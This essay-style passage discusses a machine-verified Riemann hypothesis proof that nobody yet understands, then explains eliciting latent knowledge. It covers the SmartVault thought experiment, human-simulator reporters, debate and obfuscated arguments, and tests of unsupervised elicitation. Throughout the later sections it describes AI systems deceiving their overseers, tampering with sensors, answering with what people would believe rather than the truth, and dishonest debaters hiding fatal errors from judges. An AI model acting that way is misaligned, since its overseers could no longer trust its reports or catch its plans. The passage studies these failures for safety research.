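In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof is special because, in principle, you can go through it yourself and needn't take anybody's word for the result. They admit that in practice mathematicians rely on each other for results outside their own area. But the Riemann proof has 17 million lines, so even in principle nobody could check all of it personally without spending 12 years on it.

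A defender of the machine check can answer that anyone with a large enough computer can repeat it, and that a skilled programmer can write a new checker from the published rules. Trusting a checker is then more like trusting a calculator than trusting an expert. This is a good answer to doubts about whether the theorem is true, but it doesn't address Buzzard's complaint, quoted by McBurnett, that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

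Most of those who welcome the proof expect people to understand it eventually. According to Torres's summary, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson regards a Lean certificate as the strongest check available and expects mathematicians to need years to distil the ideas. Alpöge has admitted to not yet mastering large parts of the argument, but predicts that people will simplify it massively.

A theorem can be useful before anyone understands its proof, so "empty triumph" is too harsh in any case. Every published result whose only unproved assumption was the Riemann hypothesis is now a theorem. Maier gives the example of Robin's inequality, a statement about the sum of a number's divisors that mathematicians already knew to be equivalent to the hypothesis. Volunteers obtained it without any new insight by joining the proof of the hypothesis to existing Lean code.

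### Tao's case for rewarding digestion

The mathematician Terence Tao takes a position between these two. His August essay *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) divides solving a problem into five stages. Someone finds a proof, someone verifies it, someone explains it clearly, other mathematicians digest and accept it, and it becomes part of the standard theory that students learn. AI and proof checkers have made the first two stages much faster, so there is a growing backlog of proofs to explain. Tao warned that there might soon be a verified proof of a major result that no human understood well enough to explain, and such a proof appeared three months later.

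Tao suggests that nobody should publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it, and would call a proof that no human can explain "incomplete" even if a computer has verified it. By this standard, the Riemann proof was incomplete when it came out. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three results announced that day by how "digested" they were, and put the Riemann proof last. He did see one advantage, that mathematicians can ask the proof's human author for help.

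As a remedy, Tao proposes giving less credit for being first to a proof and more for explaining, refereeing and reorganising proofs. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, similarly proposes that a compelling "motivated explanation" should earn the kind of academic credit that proving an open problem has earned in the past.

AI could do the explaining too, but Tao thinks its record here is mixed, since AI-written proofs often dwell on trivial points and hurry past the new ideas. An explanation can also be too polished. In a paper by a person, an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark shows readers where the author struggled, and so where to slow down. An AI can remove these signs, leaving a text that is easy to read but hard to learn from. Reviewers lose useful clues as well, because the places where an author struggled are good places to look for mistakes.

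### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians had a version of this argument in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They showed that a smallest counterexample must contain at least one arrangement of regions from a list of well over a thousand, then used a computer to show that it couldn't contain any of them. People could follow the plan of the proof, but nobody could do the computer's part by hand.

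In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that a traditional proof is *surveyable*, meaning that a mathematician can look over the whole of it and see that it works. In his view, the computer's part of the four-color proof was not surveyable, so anyone who accepted the theorem was relying partly on a kind of experiment, in which a machine had run and produced a certain result, and would have to change their idea of what a proof is. He compared this to a community that accepts theorems because a brilliant mathematician called Simon says they are true.

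Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that Tymoczko had confused what a proof is with how people check one. We survey a proof to find out whether it is correct. If a computer lets us find that out another way, we have a new method of checking, but the idea of proof stays the same.

Teller's reply has held up well on whether to accept the result. Mathematicians came to accept the four-color theorem, and Georges Gonthier later led the effort to formalize the entire proof, including the computer's part. But Appel and Haken understood their strategy and could explain it, and the computer only worked through the cases. With the Riemann proof, people at first lacked a full explanation of the strategy as well, so Teller's reply addresses less of what they were missing.

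### Making the proof readable

Work on an explanation started at once. On 21 November, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo posted a 164-page guide to the proof, written with Claude and two other AI systems, and expanded it to 265 pages the next day. The guide covers only the zeta function and is meant to read like classical number theory. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality about prime numbers, and derives that inequality from thirteen numbered assumptions. It doesn't prove any of the assumptions outright, but it identifies which pieces it takes from the Lean code.

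Bartosz Naskręcki's illustrated atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into fourteen components and links them to the code. The overall route has three parts:

1. A very difficult argument sets an upper limit on certain sums over the prime numbers. The limit holds throughout long stretches of numbers, and there are such stretches as far out as you like.
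2. A zero to the right of the critical line would leave a trace in those sums that the limit rules out. So there are no zeros to the right.
3. The zeta function has a mirror symmetry about the line, so there are no non-trivial zeros to the left either. All of them must be on it.

The atlas describes the second and third parts as well understood. Nearly all the difficulty is in the first, which uses chains of "theta lifts", a tool from a distant part of number theory. A number theorist can therefore judge for themselves whether the limit would imply the hypothesis, but has to rely on the checkers for whether the limit holds.

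On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published a much shorter Lean proof of the same theorems. It has a readable edition of about 300,000 lines and a compact one of about 76,000. One person could read the readable edition at five seconds a line in about 417 hours, or a little over ten working weeks, though following the argument would take far longer. Rubinstein's team checked the compact edition with six kernels in about five hours, and all of them accepted it.

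McBurnett's list of efforts up to the end of November also includes a 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University, which specifies the steps he takes on trust. Axiom has extended the method to whole families of number fields, assuming three published theorems hold. This is some evidence that it is possible to build on a proof before people understand it, although it doesn't show how much of the method Axiom's staff understood.

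AI helped write several of these accounts, so reading them is assisted review. The mismatch in the Navier–Stokes case is a reason for care, because a fluent explanation could describe a different argument from the one the kernels checked. Links from each step to the code, along with an accurate list of gaps, show readers which parts have a checked proof.

### Why most outputs have no checker

A proof checker works because mathematicians can write down exactly what they are claiming and which steps they allow. Almost no other output meets these conditions. Nobody can write "this woman does not have breast cancer" as a formula that follows from the pixels of a mammogram, because its truth depends on her body. In the Los Angeles debt cases, a program could confirm that one date is less than four years after another, but not that the company's account statement was accurate.

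Computer code is somewhere in between. Programmers can prove that a program meets a formal specification, but somebody has to write the specification, and Buzzard's first question is harder to answer for a specification than for the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis fits in one sentence that experts have discussed since 1859, while a specification for hospital software might run to thousands of lines that nobody has examined before. If the specification leaves out a danger, the program can meet it and still harm a patient.

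AI may also improve fastest where checkers exist. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, said the methods behind the Riemann result should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). But a model can also write at great length where no checker exists. Suppose an AI produced a 60,000-page safety report on a chemical plant. Software could check the arithmetic, and engineers could read a sample of the pages. To find out whether the report had missed a kind of accident, though, someone would have to think of that accident and then search the whole report for it.

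## Models whose knowledge has no human translation

The Riemann proof is too long for anyone to read, but every line is in a language that people designed, so a mathematician can look up what any term means. People have no such reference for the knowledge inside a trained model. Getting a model to report what it knows when people can't find out for themselves is called *eliciting latent knowledge*. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out this problem in a report of the same name for the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. Their main example is an imaginary building called the SmartVault.

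### A vault that can fool its owner

The SmartVault protects a diamond. It has a camera, many other sensors and a lot of machinery that can work together to stop very sophisticated burglars. The owner can watch the room through the camera but doesn't know how to operate the machinery, so an AI system does it:

1. A model called the *predictor* takes the camera's recent footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries them out.
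2. People watch some of the predicted videos and rate how good they look. Another model learns to imitate their ratings.
3. A search program tries many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video gets the best rating.

People can follow some of these sequences, but most are far too complicated. A sequence they can't follow might swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it always shows a diamond. The predicted video would look perfect, so the search could easily choose that sequence.

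Extra cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues favour them. But a sophisticated enough plan could defeat those too, and the owner would have to keep adding defences against their own security system.

The predictor seems to have the information the owner needs. If it correctly predicts that the camera will still show a diamond after a burglar has stolen the real one, its calculations must somehow account for the tampering. "Is the diamond still in the room?" is a simple question with a clear answer, and Christiano and colleagues deliberately limit the problem to such questions. Developers could therefore add a *reporter*, a part that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions in English. If the reporter's answers are true, the owner can reject a bad plan without understanding how it works.

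If the owner asked the reporter about the diamond, they would have to trust its answer, so asking would not be an independent check. Their only reason to trust the answer would be the way developers had trained the reporter, so this approach depends on whether some kind of training reliably produces an honest reporter.

### Two reporters that pass the same test

The obvious way to train the reporter is on easy cases. Developers let a weak AI run the vault, so that any tampering is clumsy and people can always tell what happened. They reward the reporter for matching those people's answers, and hope its answers stay truthful when a stronger AI does things nobody can follow.

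This training could produce two different reporters. A *direct translator* translates the predictor's information about the vault into human terms. For example, the predictor might record what is at each point in space, while a person thinks only of "in the vault", "in the robber's bag" or "out of the country". The direct translator finds the point where the diamond is and gives the matching description. A *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted video to infer what a person would conclude from them, and gives that as its answer.

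Some invented cases show the difference:

| What happens | What people conclude | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody comes | Diamond is there | There | There |
| A burglar takes the diamond in full view | Diamond is gone | Gone | Gone |
| A burglar takes it after taping a crooked photo over the camera | Diamond is gone | Gone | Gone |
| A burglar takes it after feeding the camera a perfect fake picture | Diamond is there | Gone | There |

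The two reporters agree in every case that people can label correctly, so a million more of those cases wouldn't separate them. The perfect fake would separate them, but people would label it "there" and reward the human simulator. Labeling mistakes also favor the human simulator. If people mislabel five videos out of 1,000, it can match all 1,000 labels, while the direct translator matches only 995.

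Christiano and colleagues look for better training methods with a game. A "builder" proposes a method, and a "breaker" describes a possible situation in which it produces a dishonest reporter. One plausible situation is enough to defeat a method. To keep the situations simple, they imagine that the predictor and the person each reason with a *Bayes net*, a diagram of facts in which arrows show which facts affect the probability of which others. Real neural networks are messier, which they expect to make the problem harder.

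### Three attempts at better training data

Developers can distinguish the reporters using cases where the observers are wrong but someone else knows the truth. To create such cases, they could have a trusted person run the vault, try to fool the observers, and then label the result.

Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that imitates the observer will also be wrong, and will be penalised under the operator's label.

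But training could instead produce a more thorough human simulator, which checks for all 100 weaknesses as an extremely patient person would. It would do as well as the direct translator in any case a human operator could set up. A strong AI might corrupt the camera's memory using a fact about transistors that no human knows. The thorough simulator would report that the diamond was safe, because even a very patient person would think so.

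The builder next proposes teaching people about transistors, with AI assistants helping them run experiments and test theories until they understand the world as well as the predictor does. Christiano and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that these assistants are honest and competent. But the predictor learned through gradient descent, the standard way of training a network, which may acquire some kinds of knowledge with far fewer resources than science does. For example, training a model that can explain why a protein folds as it does might take far more compute than training a future version of AlphaFold that only predicts the shape.

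Christiano and colleagues want a method that adds little to the cost of training, because otherwise some developers will skip it. With spending limited in this way, people might learn only part of what the predictor has learned. A human simulator that reasoned with all the science people had learned would still miss tampering that depended on the rest of the predictor's knowledge.

People could avoid falling behind by adopting the best assumptions a computer search can find, as in Christiano's scheme for choosing Z. The counterexample here is *ontology mismatch*. An ontology is the set of concepts someone uses to describe the world, and the assumptions that predict best might not include "diamond" or "robber" at all. A person could use them to calculate the colour of every pixel in the video and still have no idea whether the diamond was in the room. They would then be unable to label the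 videos, which was the reason for adopting the assumptions. (The human prior favours familiar concepts, but as with the huskies on snow, enough data can outweigh it.)

The simplest mismatch is between a person who thinks in terms of solid objects and an AI that thinks in terms of atoms. An AI could also predict the distant future using principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual believes. Christiano and colleagues find such tidy examples useful but worry more about a messy mismatch, in which people wouldn't even recognise the AI's concepts as concepts. A correct translation might still exist, but it could be very long, and nobody knows how to ensure that training finds it.

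### Penalising the human simulator

As the reporters' answers don't separate them, Christiano and colleagues also considered penalising features of how a reporter works. They found a possible way round each penalty:

| What developers penalise | Why this might favour the direct translator | How the human simulator could still win |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | It needs only a definition of each human concept, not a model of all human reasoning | If the predictor is large enough, translating it is more complicated than imitating a person |
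| Computing time | It can look up what the predictor has already worked out | Imitating a person may be quick in the training cases |
| Using results the predictor reaches late | The predictor works out where the diamond is before it finishes the video | It may be clear early on that nobody will notice a theft |
| Working with many different predictors | It fits one predictor, while a human simulator can use any predictor's video | It could memorise its own predictor and answer nonsensically for the others |
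| Inconsistent answers across cases | Honest answers should fit together | It could learn to pass every consistency check that people can apply |

The penalty on late results would apply, for example, if a robber stole the diamond and hid the theft behind a fake screen that later ripped. The direct translator can answer once the predictor has computed that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed whether the screen will rip, because this affects what a person will believe.

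But suppose a more careful robber tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. After the tampering, people will certainly believe the diamond is safe, even though the robber may not have taken it yet. A reporter under pressure to answer early can output "safe" straight away.

These counterexamples vary in strength. Christiano and colleagues call their argument against consistency checks "very far from watertight", and they do not rule out that a clever set of training cases could make honesty the quickest way to answer.

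### Will the worst case happen?

All of these counterexamples are possible, but they may not occur in practice. The predictor already computes where the diamond is, so reporting that location may be the easiest behavior to learn. Language models also learn from human writing, which makes them more likely to acquire the concept of a diamond. Christiano and colleagues agree that training on easy cases might be enough.

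"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" studies the worst case because a method that relies on AI being unable to outsmart people could stop working soon after AI becomes able to, and there might be little warning and no time to find a replacement. The paper also points out that researchers can't recognise much of what language models compute. When a model uses the word "diamond", it may be reporting what it has worked out, or only predicting what a person would write.

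A milder version of the problem doesn't require a very powerful AI. Suppose developers train a mammography program to match radiologists' opinions instead of patients' later diagnoses. The program might internally distinguish a kind of tumour that radiologists usually miss, but still repeat their mistake in its answers.

Another hopeful reply is that people could easily recognise the right translation once they had it. Christiano and colleagues imagine that our universe is a simulation and the aliens running it give us the code and a program that turns it into video. Without the program, working out the code might take tens of thousands of years. But if we could watch ourselves walking around as the code ran, the match between the code and everyday things might "click into place" within a few years.

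Christiano and colleagues consider this reply insufficient because they want to know how people would recognise the right translation for any predictor they might get. A translation can agree with everything people have checked and still be a human simulator. A feeling that everything fits is also weak evidence. The physicians using CORA, for example, saw support in the cited sources for wrong answers.

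Christiano nevertheless thought there was about a 50% chance that a worst-case solution is possible. The 2021 estimate of the chance of major progress within a year was 25%.

### Assumptions that would take 7,600 years to read

Written assumptions can be too long for a person to review, even if every sentence uses familiar concepts. Christiano originally imagined that Z might contain trillions of words. At 250 words a minute, reading one trillion words without a break would take about 7,600 years.

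Christiano proposed having a model produce any part of Z on request, instead of writing Z out in full. Z would exist only implicitly, as the text the model would give if someone asked for all of it. Finding anything in such a long text would be difficult, so he suggested organising it as a tree in which complicated objects lead to simpler ones, until a person can read them directly.

A trillion words fill four billion pages of 250 words. Suppose one page summarises each group of ten pages, another page summarises each group of ten summaries, and so on. Ten layers of summaries cover everything, and a person can get from the top summary to any original page by reading 11 pages in total.

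Somebody still has to work out which 11 pages matter. In *amplification*, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, AI assistants answer those (splitting them further if necessary), and the person combines the answers. In *debate*, two AIs argue over what to predict if everything in Z is true, each quoting short passages from Z, and the person decides which has the better case. In his talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman explains that the aim is for a person to have fully understood, by the end of the process, why any answer people rely on is correct.

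Both methods are assisted review, because AI chooses the passages, explains why they matter and writes the summaries. The person can judge the 11 pages directly but depends on AI for the other four billion. If one of those pages contains an important exception that no summary mentions, the person has no way to notice it.

Debate is meant to solve this by giving the other AI a reason to point out the exception. But Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes tests with human debaters and judges that revealed the *obfuscated arguments* problem: a dishonest debater can often construct an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to find.

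Suppose such an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false without being able to say which step fails. A judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1% chance of finding the error. If the judge accepts every argument that nobody has refuted, this one will succeed, but rejecting every argument that is too long to check would also rule out many sound ones. Barnes and Christiano had no solution, and thought the problem might limit amplification too.

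*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why the arguments get so long. A computation that an AI can judge in a fairly short form may need vastly more steps in a form people can judge. If the number of steps were squared, for example, a million steps for an AI would become a trillion for a person. The debaters can explore only one path through the longer version, and a dishonest debater can exploit the parts they leave unexplored.

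The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the problem as an unequal contest in which the dishonest debater does something easy and the honest one has to solve something hard in response. A newer method called *prover-estimator debate* is meant to make the contest fairer. One AI breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other only has to estimate how likely each is to be true, without finding the flaw. The method's guarantee holds only if tiny changes in those estimates don't greatly affect the final answer.

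Choosing a very long Z is also difficult because, as the four-sided die showed, people can't judge how plausible a whole text is by looking at a few statements at a time. Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of AI debate, raised this concern in "Learning the smooth prior", which *Notes on Learning the Prior* explains. A text's plausibility depends on how all its statements are related. For example, a thousand rewordings of one statement are as likely to be true together as that statement is alone.

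Irving's example suggests that the statements may not fall into the small, separate groups that would make the calculation manageable. A language model can start with a sentence about huskies looking like wolves and change it slightly, again and again, until it becomes one about ripe tomatoes being red. Each sentence means nearly the same as its neighbours, but the first and last are unrelated, and there is no obvious place to divide the series. A statement may therefore overlap with far more others than a person can consider together. A dishonest debater could exploit this by showing the judge only small groups of statements that seem compatible.

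In a comment on *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Irving describes two remaining ways to make such a system safe. People's estimates from small groups of statements might be accurate enough to keep the error within the safety margin. Otherwise, something like eliciting latent knowledge has to work, and developers have to restrict the model to acting on knowledge that people can interpret.

Irving also thinks Z will probably end up being the network's weights, or something very similar. In that case, even a reader who had 7,600 years to study Z would need a translation. Christiano had reached a similar view by then and was working on the case where a person has plenty of time to study Z, leaving the problem of limited time for later.

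### What researchers have learned since 2021

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a general solution. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that one broad class of methods can't guarantee success. The paper defines an honest answer as the one the model considers most probable. An honest answer may be false, for instance if a weather model has too few measurements to tell whether the sun was shining. But in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable model's honest answers are also true if it has enough information.

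They explain the main result using a model that judges whether computer code is correct:

1. During training, an engineer labels the code and never makes a mistake. An honest model and a model that predicts the engineer's opinion both get every answer right.
2. The training method rewards answers and has no preference between two models that perform equally well. It may therefore produce either one.
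3. Later, someone writes code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to see. The honest model says that the code is faulty, and the other model says that it is fine.

If the engineer makes mistakes during training that a model can learn to predict, every model that gets the best possible score will give the engineer's opinion instead of an honest answer.

Friedl and colleagues make much the same argument as the one about the vault, but they state exactly what it depends on. They prove that training with perfect labels *may* produce the wrong model, but they don't give a probability. Their theorem applies only to methods that don't favour some equally capable models over others, so a method that examined the model's internal workings, or favoured honest models in some other way, could still succeed. They also assume that the model and the developers describe the world using the same variables,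 so they don't deal with ontology mismatch.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes telling the model during training how good its evaluator is, so that it learns how answers should change as evaluators improve. When using the model, developers then ask for the answer that an ideal evaluator would reward. The proposal relies on earlier evidence that models can often estimate whether their own answers are right. But the model still has to extrapolate from the evaluators it has encountered to an ideal one it hasn't. It might instead extrapolate to an extremely patient person who checks all 100 weaknesses in the camera but still knows nothing about the transistors.

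### Testing methods on questions people can't check

Other researchers look for a model's knowledge in its internal activity. One common method, *contrast-consistent search*, is a form of *unsupervised elicitation*, meaning that it needs no examples labelled with the right answer. Researchers give the model a claim followed by "yes", then the same claim followed by "no", and record its internal activity each time. They then look for a pattern that gives the two versions confident, opposite scores. A pattern that tracks truth would do this, because if "yes" is right then "no" is wrong. In a related approach, *easy-to-hard generalisation*, researchers train on simple questions with known answers and hope that the result carries over to difficult ones.

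Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They chose questions with known answers, but withheld the answers from the methods and used them only to score the results. They argue that earlier tests were too easy in three ways, and built tests that are harder in those ways.

*Something stands out more than the truth.* In one test, the methods had to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a maths problem. When the question mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, most methods became over 10 percentage points less accurate. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. In another test, the methods had to judge whether political statements were factually correct. All but one type of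 method gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning more closely than their accuracy.

This is the test most relevant to the vault. Whether someone agrees with a claim also has a yes-or-no answer, so a method that searches for confident, opposite scores can pick up whether someone agrees with a claim instead of whether it is true. A reviewer would then mistake something like a human simulator's answers for a direct translator's.

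*Nearly all the examples are of one kind.* A company that wants to detect malicious computer commands will have plenty of safe examples but perhaps no malicious ones. Canavan and colleagues measured how often a method ranked a randomly chosen safe sequence of commands above a malicious one, where guessing would give 50%. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, only easy-to-hard generalisation exceeded 75%. This method was trained on comparisons of two numbers and no commands. It reached 87% with the larger of two language models and 67% with the smaller.

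The results on the maths problems were less consistent. Training only on correct solutions made the unsupervised probes (the methods that read internal activity) worse, as expected. But training only on wrong solutions left them as good as before or better, which surprised the researchers.

*Some questions have no answer the model could know.* Canavan and colleagues mixed maths problems with political opinions, about which a good method should be unsure. They measured how much of the variation in the scores came from the maths. A share of 50% would mean a method was as confident about politics as about maths, and no method they tested reached 60%. Their March summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), adds that one method marked every politically liberal answer as correct.

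Canavan and colleagues also tried to improve unsupervised methods by combining them with training on easy questions, which they hoped would rule out irrelevant patterns. They also took weighted votes among many patterns, hoping that at least one tracked the truth. One kind of vote avoided confusing politics with accuracy, but it failed a similar test on offensive comments. No method was reliable on all three challenges.

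The tests used two versions of Llama 3.1, a model from 2024, and the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Newer models might do better. Mixing maths with politics is also rather artificial, and some methods just learned to tell the two subjects apart. But the researchers helped the unsupervised probes by using the right answers to decide which end of each probe's scale meant "true", which the probes can't determine themselves. They also didn't test models that deliberately interfere with the methods.

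Canavan and colleagues could see these failures only because they had the right answers. In their example of a real use, searching for AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice, nobody has those answers. A method that had learned to detect something other than truth could keep producing confident scores, with no sign of a problem until it caused serious harm.
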